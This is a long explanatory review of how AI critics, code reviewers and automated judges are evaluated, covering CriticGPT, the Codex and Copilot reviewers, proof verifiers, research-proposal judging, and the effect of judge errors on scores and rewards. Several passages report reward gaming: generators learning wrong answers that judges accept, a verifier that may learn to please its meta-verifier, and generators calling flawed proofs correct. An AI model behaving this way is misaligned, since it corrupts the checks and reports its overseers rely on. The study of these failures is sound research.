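
Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With a length bonus of 0.05 per comment, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.20, the totals are 1.40 and 1.70, and the longer one ranks higher. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

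McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT and with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code, but both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters also preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

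Inserted bugs may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, so the researchers also used ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had found a fault. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model critiques to human ones for 63% of these naturally occurring errors. According to OpenAI's summary, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. Because the two accounts conflict, the figure is uncertain evidence of an advantage over people. It also doesn't measure precision, because raters could prefer a critique that contained a false claim.

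CriticGPT reported fewer invented faults and nitpicks than ChatGPT, but far more than the contractors did. Critics that invented more faults also tended to catch more real ones. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious, and on the naturally occurring errors it could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. These teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people alone, with fewer invented faults and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those by unassisted people more than 60% of the time. But the teams still reported more false or trivial faults than unassisted people, and OpenAI found that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading an invented fault.

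CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique marked down supposedly flawless answers as severely only 6% of the time. The two groups are not fully comparable because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group, and some reviewers may have accepted false claims.

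### A reviewer with access to the whole project

CriticGPT worked on short answers in which the fault was usually in one place. On a pull request, a critic given only the changed lines may miss a fault those lines cause elsewhere, or report one that the rest of the project already prevents.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read the entire repository and run code. In the paper's tests, these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved the results further. When people evaluated reviews of recent open-source changes, they found that GPT-5, shown only the changed lines, caught many important problems but also made many false claims.

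The team deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to choose findings that maximize this expected value:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth posting if its value is above zero. Rearranging gives the minimum probability of being correct:

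P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a bug would take up 120 minutes later, a comment about it is worth posting when its chance of being correct is above 15/130, or about 12%. If a spelling mistake would take up only 4 minutes, the threshold is 15/14, which is more than 100%, so even a comment that is certain to be correct would waste the developer's time. Precision is therefore an incomplete measure of a reviewer's usefulness, because it counts a serious bug and a spelling mistake equally.

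Developers can instruct the Codex reviewer to report only problems that are certain and critical, or as many findings as possible, because the harm from a missed fault or a false alarm differs between projects. OpenAI favours a more sensitive checker for training, where a false alarm does not interrupt a person.

### Developers' reactions to comments

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The share of comments that were correct could be higher or lower, because an author may ignore a true comment if the problem is minor or can wait, and may follow a false one if the suggested change looks harmless, especially when Codex can make the change.

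The precision behind such a figure depends on both kinds of exception:

precision = 0.527 × share of followed comments that are true + 0.473 × share of ignored comments that are true

If 90% of the followed comments and 40% of the ignored ones are true, precision is about 66%. If the shares are 70% and 10%, precision is about 42%.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. The reviewer may make more mistakes on Codex's code, or authors may handle those pull requests differently. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. They also report that more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, though developers who react may differ from those who don't.

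Anthropic released a competing product, Code Review, on March 9, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts extremely efficient but pricey code checking tool for developers* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes how several agents search for bugs in parallel, check the findings and rank them by severity. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure is an unreliable estimate of the error rate, because an engineer can ignore a false finding without marking it. A large share of the comments could still have led to no change, so the figure does not show that this reviewer is more precise than OpenAI's.

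GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in August that developers can now give a reason when they mark a comment as resolved. Without a reason, it is unclear whether the developer fixed the reported fault or dismissed the comment as false.

### Faults missing from the answer key

The other common way to assess a critic is to test it on code with known faults. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes using both these tests and signals from real pull requests. Tests on known faults have a different weakness, which is that the list of faults may be incomplete.

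Suppose a program has ten faults, but the list used to test a critic contains only six. Of the critic's eight comments, four match the list, two identify real faults missing from it, and two are false. The critic's true precision is 6/8, or 75%, but the test gives 4/8, or 50%. Its true recall is 6/10, or 60%, but the test gives 4/6, or 67%. The incomplete list therefore makes the critic look less precise and more thorough than it is.

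Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation their reviewer could use and measured how many known faults it found. Those faults came from an earlier reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed. Even with much less computation than the generator had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious faults. As computation was reduced, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. The test could not establish whether the new findings from longer reviews were correct, or how many faults both reviewers had missed.

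Critics also miss many of the issues that human reviewers raise. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 350 pull requests and gave them only the changed lines. The models found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The missing context probably explains some of the low recall, but people also raise questions of taste or design that a bug-finding critic may have good reason to leave out.

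Anthropic's reviewer may miss more issues in long changes than in short ones. It found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and 0.5 in those with fewer than 50. That is fewer than 0.75 issues per 100 lines in the large pull requests, but more than 1 in the small ones. These figures are only indirect evidence about recall, since long changes may also contain more routine code.

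### Several reviewers for the same change

Separate reviews of the same code often find different faults, even when they come from the same model. GitHub now uses this to raise recall and then filters the combined findings. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, describes three versions of its reviewer:

| Version | Reviewers | Filter | Estimated share of issues caught | Findings per review | Median cost |
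|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | Just over 1 | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another model checks the findings | 61% | Just over 1 | $1.18 |
| Max | 8 | Another model checks the findings | 67% | About 2 | $7.90 |

Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Max found more issues but was less precise, like the longer critiques in the earlier example. However, the difference may partly reflect the code being reviewed, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including many from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

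GitHub also compared one model with two on ReviewBench, a set of 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) combines several sources to decide which issues are real, which should leave fewer gaps than a single list. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup with one model.

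The checking model can read files outside the proposed change. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. Another file already handled missing products, so Copilot had reason to drop the comment. Reviewers who had not read that file might have voted to keep it.

Voting works best when reviewers make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has an independent 10% chance of reporting the same false fault, at least two of them will report it only 2.8% of the time. But if all three misread the code in the same way, voting won't remove the false fault.

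*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports an extreme case in which more than 80 agents, some explicitly told to disprove the finding, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacted to malformed ones. A single test on the running software showed that the flaw did not exist.

Security reports take particularly long to check. In a study by the security company Forescout, which Pogorelec also describes, researchers confirmed 99 vulnerabilities among 312 distinct candidates, or 32%. The automated analysis took about 10 hours. Checking took about 80, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate and 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability. When a smaller share of reports is real, the checking can become unmanageable. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the developers of the data-transfer tool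 curl closed their reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Models can also filter warnings from conventional tools that search code for suspicious patterns. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method classified such warnings with 93% to 94% accuracy on industrial code. Its recall remained below the 90% that companies expect, so people still had to review some of the warnings. Such a filter also cannot find bugs that the original tool missed.

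### Judges that check critiques

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, directly tested whether judges can recognize false critiques. Fourteen models each corrected 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and wrote feedback on particular lines. The same models then judged all the feedback, with access to the task, the student's program, the proposed correction and the test results.

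Human experts labelled 5,973 comments by six of the models and judged 453 (about 7.6%) invalid. Most of the invalid comments made incorrect suggestions, and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

| Judge or voting rule | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Most single judges | Over 96% | Under 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges | 95.5% | 30.9% |

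Most judges therefore had a false acceptance rate above 75%. This has little effect on their overall accuracy because so few comments are invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right about 92% of the time. Filtering with the first judge would raise the share of valid comments only from 92.4% to about 94%.

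Jin and Chen found the opposite error when judges assessed programs: the judges rejected many that were correct. Both results may arise because judges too readily treat code as faulty, whether they report the fault themselves or a critique reports it. The experiments used different models and prompts, so this is only a possibility.

A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most judges made the same mistake. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments. More than a quarter of them got past every judge, so even a veto by a single judge would have missed those.

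The veto is also less affected by missing votes. The judges failed to give a usable label in 9.7% of cases, often because they did not reproduce the comment or its line number correctly. A rule that requires eight votes for "valid" can reject a good comment because some votes are missing, whereas the veto counts only explicit votes for "invalid".

Jain and colleagues also developed a correction for estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid. Let g be that share, a the share of valid comments that a judge accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then:

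share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × f

g = (share accepted − f) / (a − f)

If a judge with a = 96% and f = 75% accepts 94% of a model's comments, the corrected estimate is (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. If it accepts 95%, the estimate is about 95%. A one-point change in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by almost five points, so small errors matter a lot when a judge is poor at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

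To get more stable estimates, the researchers fitted the equation to all 14 models and 14 judges at once. They used human labels to anchor the estimates and gave the most weight to matching how often each judge rejected invalid comments. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced it to about the level of the best vote, 2.8 points, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2.

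The method still needs a lot of human work. For each labelled model, someone must check every comment, about 1,000 on average, so the best result used roughly 5,000 labels. That result used five of the six labelled models for calibration, which left only one for each test. The 1.2 points are therefore an average of single errors, while the 2.8 points are the largest of six errors, and this difference may account for part of the improvement.

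The correction also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model whose feedback it checks. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes that the judge accepts more often, which would make the estimate too high. Even an accurate estimate applies only to the feedback as a whole, so a student who learns that 90% of the comments are valid still has to work out which ones are not.

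## How far can a judge be trusted on reasoning that no test can check?

A judge's reliability depends mostly on what it can compare the reasoning with. In two small studies from 2026, judges that had a reference solution agreed with human experts on 82% and 96% of overall verdicts. Without a reference solution, judges were correct about 77% to 88% of the time on olympiad proofs. On research proposals, where experts' opinions are the only standard, the best model matched the experts 60% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

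| What is available | What it settles | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A known final answer | Whether the answer is right | Whether the reasoning supports it |
| A reference solution | One valid way to the answer | Whether a different way is also valid |
| A formal proof checker | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |
| Expert opinion | What those experts think | Whether they are right |

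### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 15/54 into 1/4, although the right value is 5/18. An answer key compares only the final result, so it reveals an error when the answer is wrong, but gives full marks when a false method, a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out lead to the right answer.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied shortcuts, in which a model guesses, extends a pattern from a few cases or searches numerically when the problem calls for a derivation. The share of shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Depending on the model, shortcuts made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct.

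A shortcut can still be a valid argument. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a search replaced the intended number theory. The matching product still proves the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation. They label a solution a shortcut if it avoids the skill the problem was meant to test, even if its argument is valid.

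Their automatic judge, which was not shown the right answers, agreed with experts on 75.4% of 300 solutions. Calling every solution clean would have matched the experts on about 65%. The judge caught 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had marked, and the other reported figures imply that about a third of its flags were on solutions the experts considered clean. Because it missed about as many shortcuts as it falsely flagged, the share of solutions it flagged was close to the experts' (32.4% against 35.2%), even though many of its individual verdicts were wrong.

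*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) also compared answers with reasoning, using 105 answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An automatic procedure had already approved the reasoning behind all of them. 92 answers matched the key, but a model that audited the reasoning rejected it for 25 of those 92. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because the auditor saw a shortened version of the reasoning. The counts also imply that the auditor accepted the reasoning behind 4 of the 13 wrong answers, so it was sometimes too lenient.

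### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge's verdict can be right by luck, just as a final answer can. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) examined this with programs that simulate physical systems such as heat flow and waves, which can run without an error and still compute impossible physics. They took 32 correct simulations, planted small defects such as a reversed sign in a copy of each, and varied the comments and variable names to get 256 programs.

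The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each at two reasoning settings. They read a program, gave a verdict, and could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified version of the program, before revising their verdict. Across the four settings, they rejected 488 of 512 faulty programs, or 95%.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the reasons for these 488 rejections with the defects in the code. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every real defect in 31% of cases and made a false claim about the code in 21%. In one case with reasoning turned off, it correctly reported that a simulation produced invalid numbers but attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed. That calculation was correct, and the defect was a reversed sign elsewhere.

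Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect every time, and only 3% to 5% of its explanations contained a false claim. But at its higher setting, it accepted one faulty wave simulation after a numerical check, because the check tested behaviour that the faulty program had produced.

A judge may correctly reject some faulty work only because it tends to reject work in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 25% of the sound programs when it judged without reasoning and the code contained misleading comments. In a related test, eight open-weight models looked for conflicts between a simulation's code, equations, description and output. They reported a conflict in 63% of the cases with faulty code, but also in 47% of the cases where everything matched.

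These findings about reasons depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgement, so a human expert independently assessed 20 of the explanations. The two agreed on whether the explanation named a real defect in 19 cases, and on whether it made a false claim in 18. In all three disagreements, Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgement was harsher. All three concerned Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the error rates reported for that model may be somewhat too high. With only 20 cases, the 90% agreement on false claims is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%.

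### Comparing reasoning with a reference solution

Gemini 3.1 Pro could compare each faulty program with the sound original. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a similar advantage on reasoning in words. They asked models to explain how to solve programming contest problems before writing any code. Gemini 3 Pro then judged each explanation with access to the official one.

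A medallist of the International Olympiad in Informatics assessed 22 of the explanations, which GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 11 problems. The medallist did not know which model had written each one.

| Question | Explanations | Judge agrees with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Is the algorithm correct? | 22 | 81.8% |
| If correct, in what way (for example, the official method or another)? | 15 | 73.3% |
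| If incorrect, why? | 7 | 71.4% |
| If incorrect, how serious is the error? | 7 | 42.9% |

The judge and the expert agreed on whether the explanation was correct in 18 of 22 cases (82%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. The expert called 15 of the explanations correct, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed on 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 61% to 93%, so the judge could be mediocre or very good. Its ratings of how serious an error is were too unreliable to use.

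The models also wrote programs from their explanations, and the results give the expert's labels some independent support. Of the 15 explanations that the expert called correct, 12 led to a program that passed all the official tests, while none of the 7 called incorrect did. The three programs that failed after correct explanations were slow or fragile, so a failed program does not prove that the plan behind it was wrong.

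Agreement was higher on mathematical proofs in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026). The judge had a reference solution but could accept other approaches. It scored each proof from 0 to 7, and 5 or more counted as solved. Human graders who had not seen the judge's scores agreed with it on whether the problem was solved for 48 of 50 proofs, but gave the same score for only 30. In every disagreement the judge gave the lower score, including a 0 for one proof that the human graders considered perfect.

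The judge accepted none of the 12 proofs that human graders decided did not solve the problem. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a judge that wrongly accepts 20% of such proofs would still have a 7% chance of accepting none of the 12. The judge and the human graders also used the same reference solution, which may have led both to the same mistake.

*ComBench* (2026) reports that a manual audit fully accepted 45 of 50 automatic grades for combinatorics proofs. The auditors assessed the judge's score together with its rationale. This favours the judge more than having the auditors grade the proofs blind, because a persuasive rationale can influence the person checking it.

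### Proofs with no solution to compare

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A judge that accepted every proof would score 50%. The models' scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

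The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a false argument and judged it correct. In other cases it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument, then passed the proof as if the proof had included it.

Naik and colleagues turned this habit into a test. One of their prompts tells the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Across 12 such prompts, each with a different way of looking for errors, GPT-OSS-120B found the annotated error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. But another model made the annotations, and the researchers checked only 15 of the 140 themselves.

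Prompts that tell a judge to search hard for errors also make it reject correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them with some prompts in this set. A strict step-by-step prompt from earlier research lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points for the same reason. Naik and colleagues therefore combined 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least 8 approved it. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Three repeated runs also gave the same verdict on 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%.

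*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) likewise found that the best cheap open-weight judges match frontier judges on pass-or-fail verdicts, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote improved precision, while a majority vote improved recall. But *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rejected GPT-OSS-120B and two other inexpensive judges because they were too inaccurate or biased towards some generators. The results are compatible, since a judge can be accurate on average and still make most of its errors in one generator's favour.

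Judges' leniency is more visible on harder mathematics. On university-level proofs in *QEDBENCH* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, while human experts passed 67.7%. Even if the model passed every proof that the experts passed, it also passed about 70% of those they failed.

Experts do not agree perfectly either. For graph theory answers to prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, *GTBench* (2026) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 between human graders and 0.50 between the humans and the judge. Part of a judge's apparent error therefore reflects disagreement over how complete a proof has to be.

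### A verifier for the verifier

A judge can also give a proof the right score and cite faults that do not exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this when they trained a judge, which they call the verifier, to assess proofs without a reference solution. The verifier lists the faults it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Experts scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the verifier's reward was:

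score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 4 and the expert scores it 0. A verifier that misses this error, reports a nonexistent one in step 2 and also scores the proof 0 would earn the full reward of 1. Training would then encourage it to report errors that don't exist.

Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and scores whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that experts had rated. As long as the verifier's output had the required format, its reward became:

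reward = score reward × meta-verifier's score

If the meta-verifier recognises that the fault in step 2 is invented and scores the analysis 0, the reward falls from 1 to 0.

With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these quality figures, and its scores were also part of the training reward, so some of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. New expert ratings would be stronger evidence.

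Shao and colleagues argue that checking a listed fault is easier than finding one. But the general-purpose judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback about programs accepted most of the invalid comments, so the task may need specific training. Checking listed faults also doesn't reveal the ones the verifier overlooked. To find those, Shao and colleagues ran 64 analyses of the same proof. If each had an independent 10% chance of noticing a subtle fault, all 64 would miss it only 0.1% of the time. The protection would be weaker if the analyses tended to miss the same faults, as with votes among code reviewers.

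They also trained the generator to assess its own proofs, because it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

A generator that produces a worthless proof receives 0.24 if its self-assessment reports the failure and explains it well, and 0 if its self-assessment gives the proof full marks. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1.

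The strongest evidence for the whole system comes from human experts, who graded its best proofs from three competitions. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These results support checking each proof many times on competition problems, but the three contests had only 24 problems.

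### What a proof checker leaves to judgement

A formal proof checker removes the need to judge a proof's steps. In a language such as Lean, the writer states the theorem and its proof in code, and a small program verifies that each step follows fixed rules. Unless the checker itself has an error, the steps of a proof it accepts are valid, even if a model wrote the proof and however confident that model was. Someone still has to read the theorem statement, the definitions it uses and any added assumptions, but these are often far shorter than the proof.

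The formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x³ = 2y³, but a translator might write the equation as x³ − 2y³ = 0. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 1 − 2 equals 0 and x = y = 1 becomes a solution. The checker would then accept a valid disproof of the formal claim, which would not disprove the original.

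A proof can also mislead if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A program's specification can also be too weak. For example, a function may be meant to return the numbers from 1 to n, while its formal specification requires only n whole numbers in ascending order. A proof could then show that `list(range(n))` meets the specification, even though it returns 0 to n − 1.

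Translation causes a further problem when the aim is to grade an existing proof written in words. The translator may repair a gap in the proof, much as GPT-OSS-120B did when it supplied missing arguments. The formal proof then shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof was complete. FaithSieve, the system that translates suspicious steps into Lean, therefore first scores whether each translation is faithful, though that score is itself a judgement.

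### Research proposals with only experts to ask

Nobody can prove that a research proposal is worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well models predict researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

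The researchers often disagreed at first. When they scored proposals individually, their preferences matched those of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal (17%) or not knowing earlier work (9%), which discussion can correct. Others came from different expectations about what an experiment would show (23%) or different views of what matters (21%), for which there may be no right answer yet.

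To get clearer labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimated that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. That figure describes human agreement on unusually clear cases, not on research proposals in general. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

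If the 92 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 60% would run from about 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times. Choosing the best of many models also favours lucky ones. If 19 judges had consistent preferences unrelated to the experts' and to one another's, the best of them would still typically score about 60%.

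Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result was more than luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. But the other 18 models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could explain, so newer models did not reliably do better. The set is large enough to suggest that models are well behind the human estimate, but too small to rank models that differ by a few points.

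The models' errors also had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared one, a difference of only about three pairs. When models were given examples of earlier preferences, they often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked. This shortcut could raise the score without improving the models' judgement of the research.

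One commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Another suggested letting models debate, as the researchers had. The 60% may understate what a model could do with more resources, and the human labels may reflect less thought than a real funding decision would.

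A larger set would reduce the sampling error. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. With that many independent items, the standard error would be about 1.5 points instead of 5, but the labels would still be opinions. A low score on TASTE is therefore evidence that a model predicts these researchers' preferences poorly, and only indirect evidence that it would choose worse research.

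## What do a judge's errors do to the scores and rewards built on it?

A judge's errors make the differences between systems look smaller than they are. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a real gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy appears as 6.5. In training, random errors mostly slow learning down. The damage is far worse when the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, because the reward then rises while the answers get worse.

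### From true accuracy to the judge's score

Let p be the generator's true accuracy, r the judge's false rejection rate, f its false acceptance rate, and q the share of answers it accepts. The equation that Jain and colleagues used for feedback applies to answers too, with 1 − r as the share of right answers that the judge accepts:

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − r − f)p

The table applies this to two judges. Judge B has about the same error rates as a typical judge in Jain and colleagues' test of feedback on student programs.

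| True accuracy | Accepted by judge A (r = 5%, f = 30%) | Accepted by judge B (r = 4%, f = 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 69.0% | 87.6% |
| 70% | 75.5% | 89.7% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 96.0% |

The factor 1 − r − f, known as Youden's index, is the fraction of a real difference that shows up in the judge's scores. It is 0.65 for judge A and 0.21 for judge B, so a real rise from 60% to 70% appears as 6.5 points under judge A and 2.1 under judge B. A perfect judge has an index of 1. At 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

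Solving for p gives the corrected score:

p = (q − f) / (1 − r − f)

When the error rates are the same for every generator and the index is positive, a judge will rank the generators correctly even without this correction, given enough answers. But a judge that makes errors needs many more answers than a perfect one. For the difference between 60% and 70% to be twice its standard error, a perfect judge needs about 180 answers from each generator, judge A about 380 and judge B about 1,820.

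### The cost of estimating the error rates

Nobody knows r and f exactly. People have to label some answers by hand, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected score:

variance of p ≈ [variance of q + (1 − p)² × variance of f + p² × variance of r] / (1 − r − f)²

Suppose people label 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the judge grades another 1,000. Only the 40 wrong answers can be used to estimate f. With judge A, the corrected score has a standard error of 5.6 points, so a true accuracy of 60% could easily be estimated as anything from 49% to 71%. With judge B, the standard error is 15.7 points and the range is 29% to 91%.

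Counting the right answers among the 100 labelled ones gives a standard error of 4.9 points, which is lower than either. Even if r and f were known exactly, judge B's 1,000 verdicts would leave a standard error of 5.0 points, so they give about as precise an estimate as 100 human labels.

When the labelled answers come from the generator being scored, a better estimate combines the human labels with the judge's verdicts. It starts with the share of the 1,000 answers that the judge accepts, then adds the human acceptance rate minus the judge's on the 100 labelled answers. The standard error is 4.0 points with judge A and 5.1 with judge B, so judge A helps a little and judge B does not help. This method also does not require the judge's error rates to be the same elsewhere.

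The correction with r and f saves labour mainly when the same set of labels is reused for many generators. Its central assumption is that the error rates stay fixed across those generators, which is least safe to assume when there are many of them.

### Error rates that differ between generators

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors automatic checkers make and how those errors affect training. In one study, a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of a weak generator's wrong answers but 83% of a strong generator's.

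Suppose two generators with these false acceptance rates are both right 60% of the time, and r is 5% for each. The judge would accept 69.8% of the answers from the first and 90.2% from the second, a gap of 20 points between equally accurate systems. Correcting the second score with the first generator's rates would give (0.902 − 0.32) / 0.63, or 92%, which is even further from the true 60%.

The false rejection rate varies too. In the same work, the judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A generator that learned to solve ten more of the hardest problems would get credit for about five of them, while the same progress on easy problems would count almost in full. So r and f depend on the generator and the problems as well as the judge, and labels collected for last year's model may be of little use in estimating them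 for this year's.

### Rewards from an unreliable judge

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The average reward is 1 − r for a right answer and f for a wrong one, so the difference is again 1 − r − f.

When two of eight attempts are right and the verdicts are perfect, the simplest form of GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. With judge A, the average advantages shrink to +0.49 and −0.16, and with judge B to +0.16 and −0.05. Right answers still get a positive advantage on average and wrong ones a negative advantage, but random variation now obscures more of the difference between them.

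*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole training run by modelling how probability moves between right and wrong answers to a question. If Youden's index is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, training drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as the index stays above zero, noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. At an index of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free judge. The model assumes that the generator sometimes finds a right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

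Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards used to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training runs end before reaching the theoretical limit. Gupta and Joshi report that at an index of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

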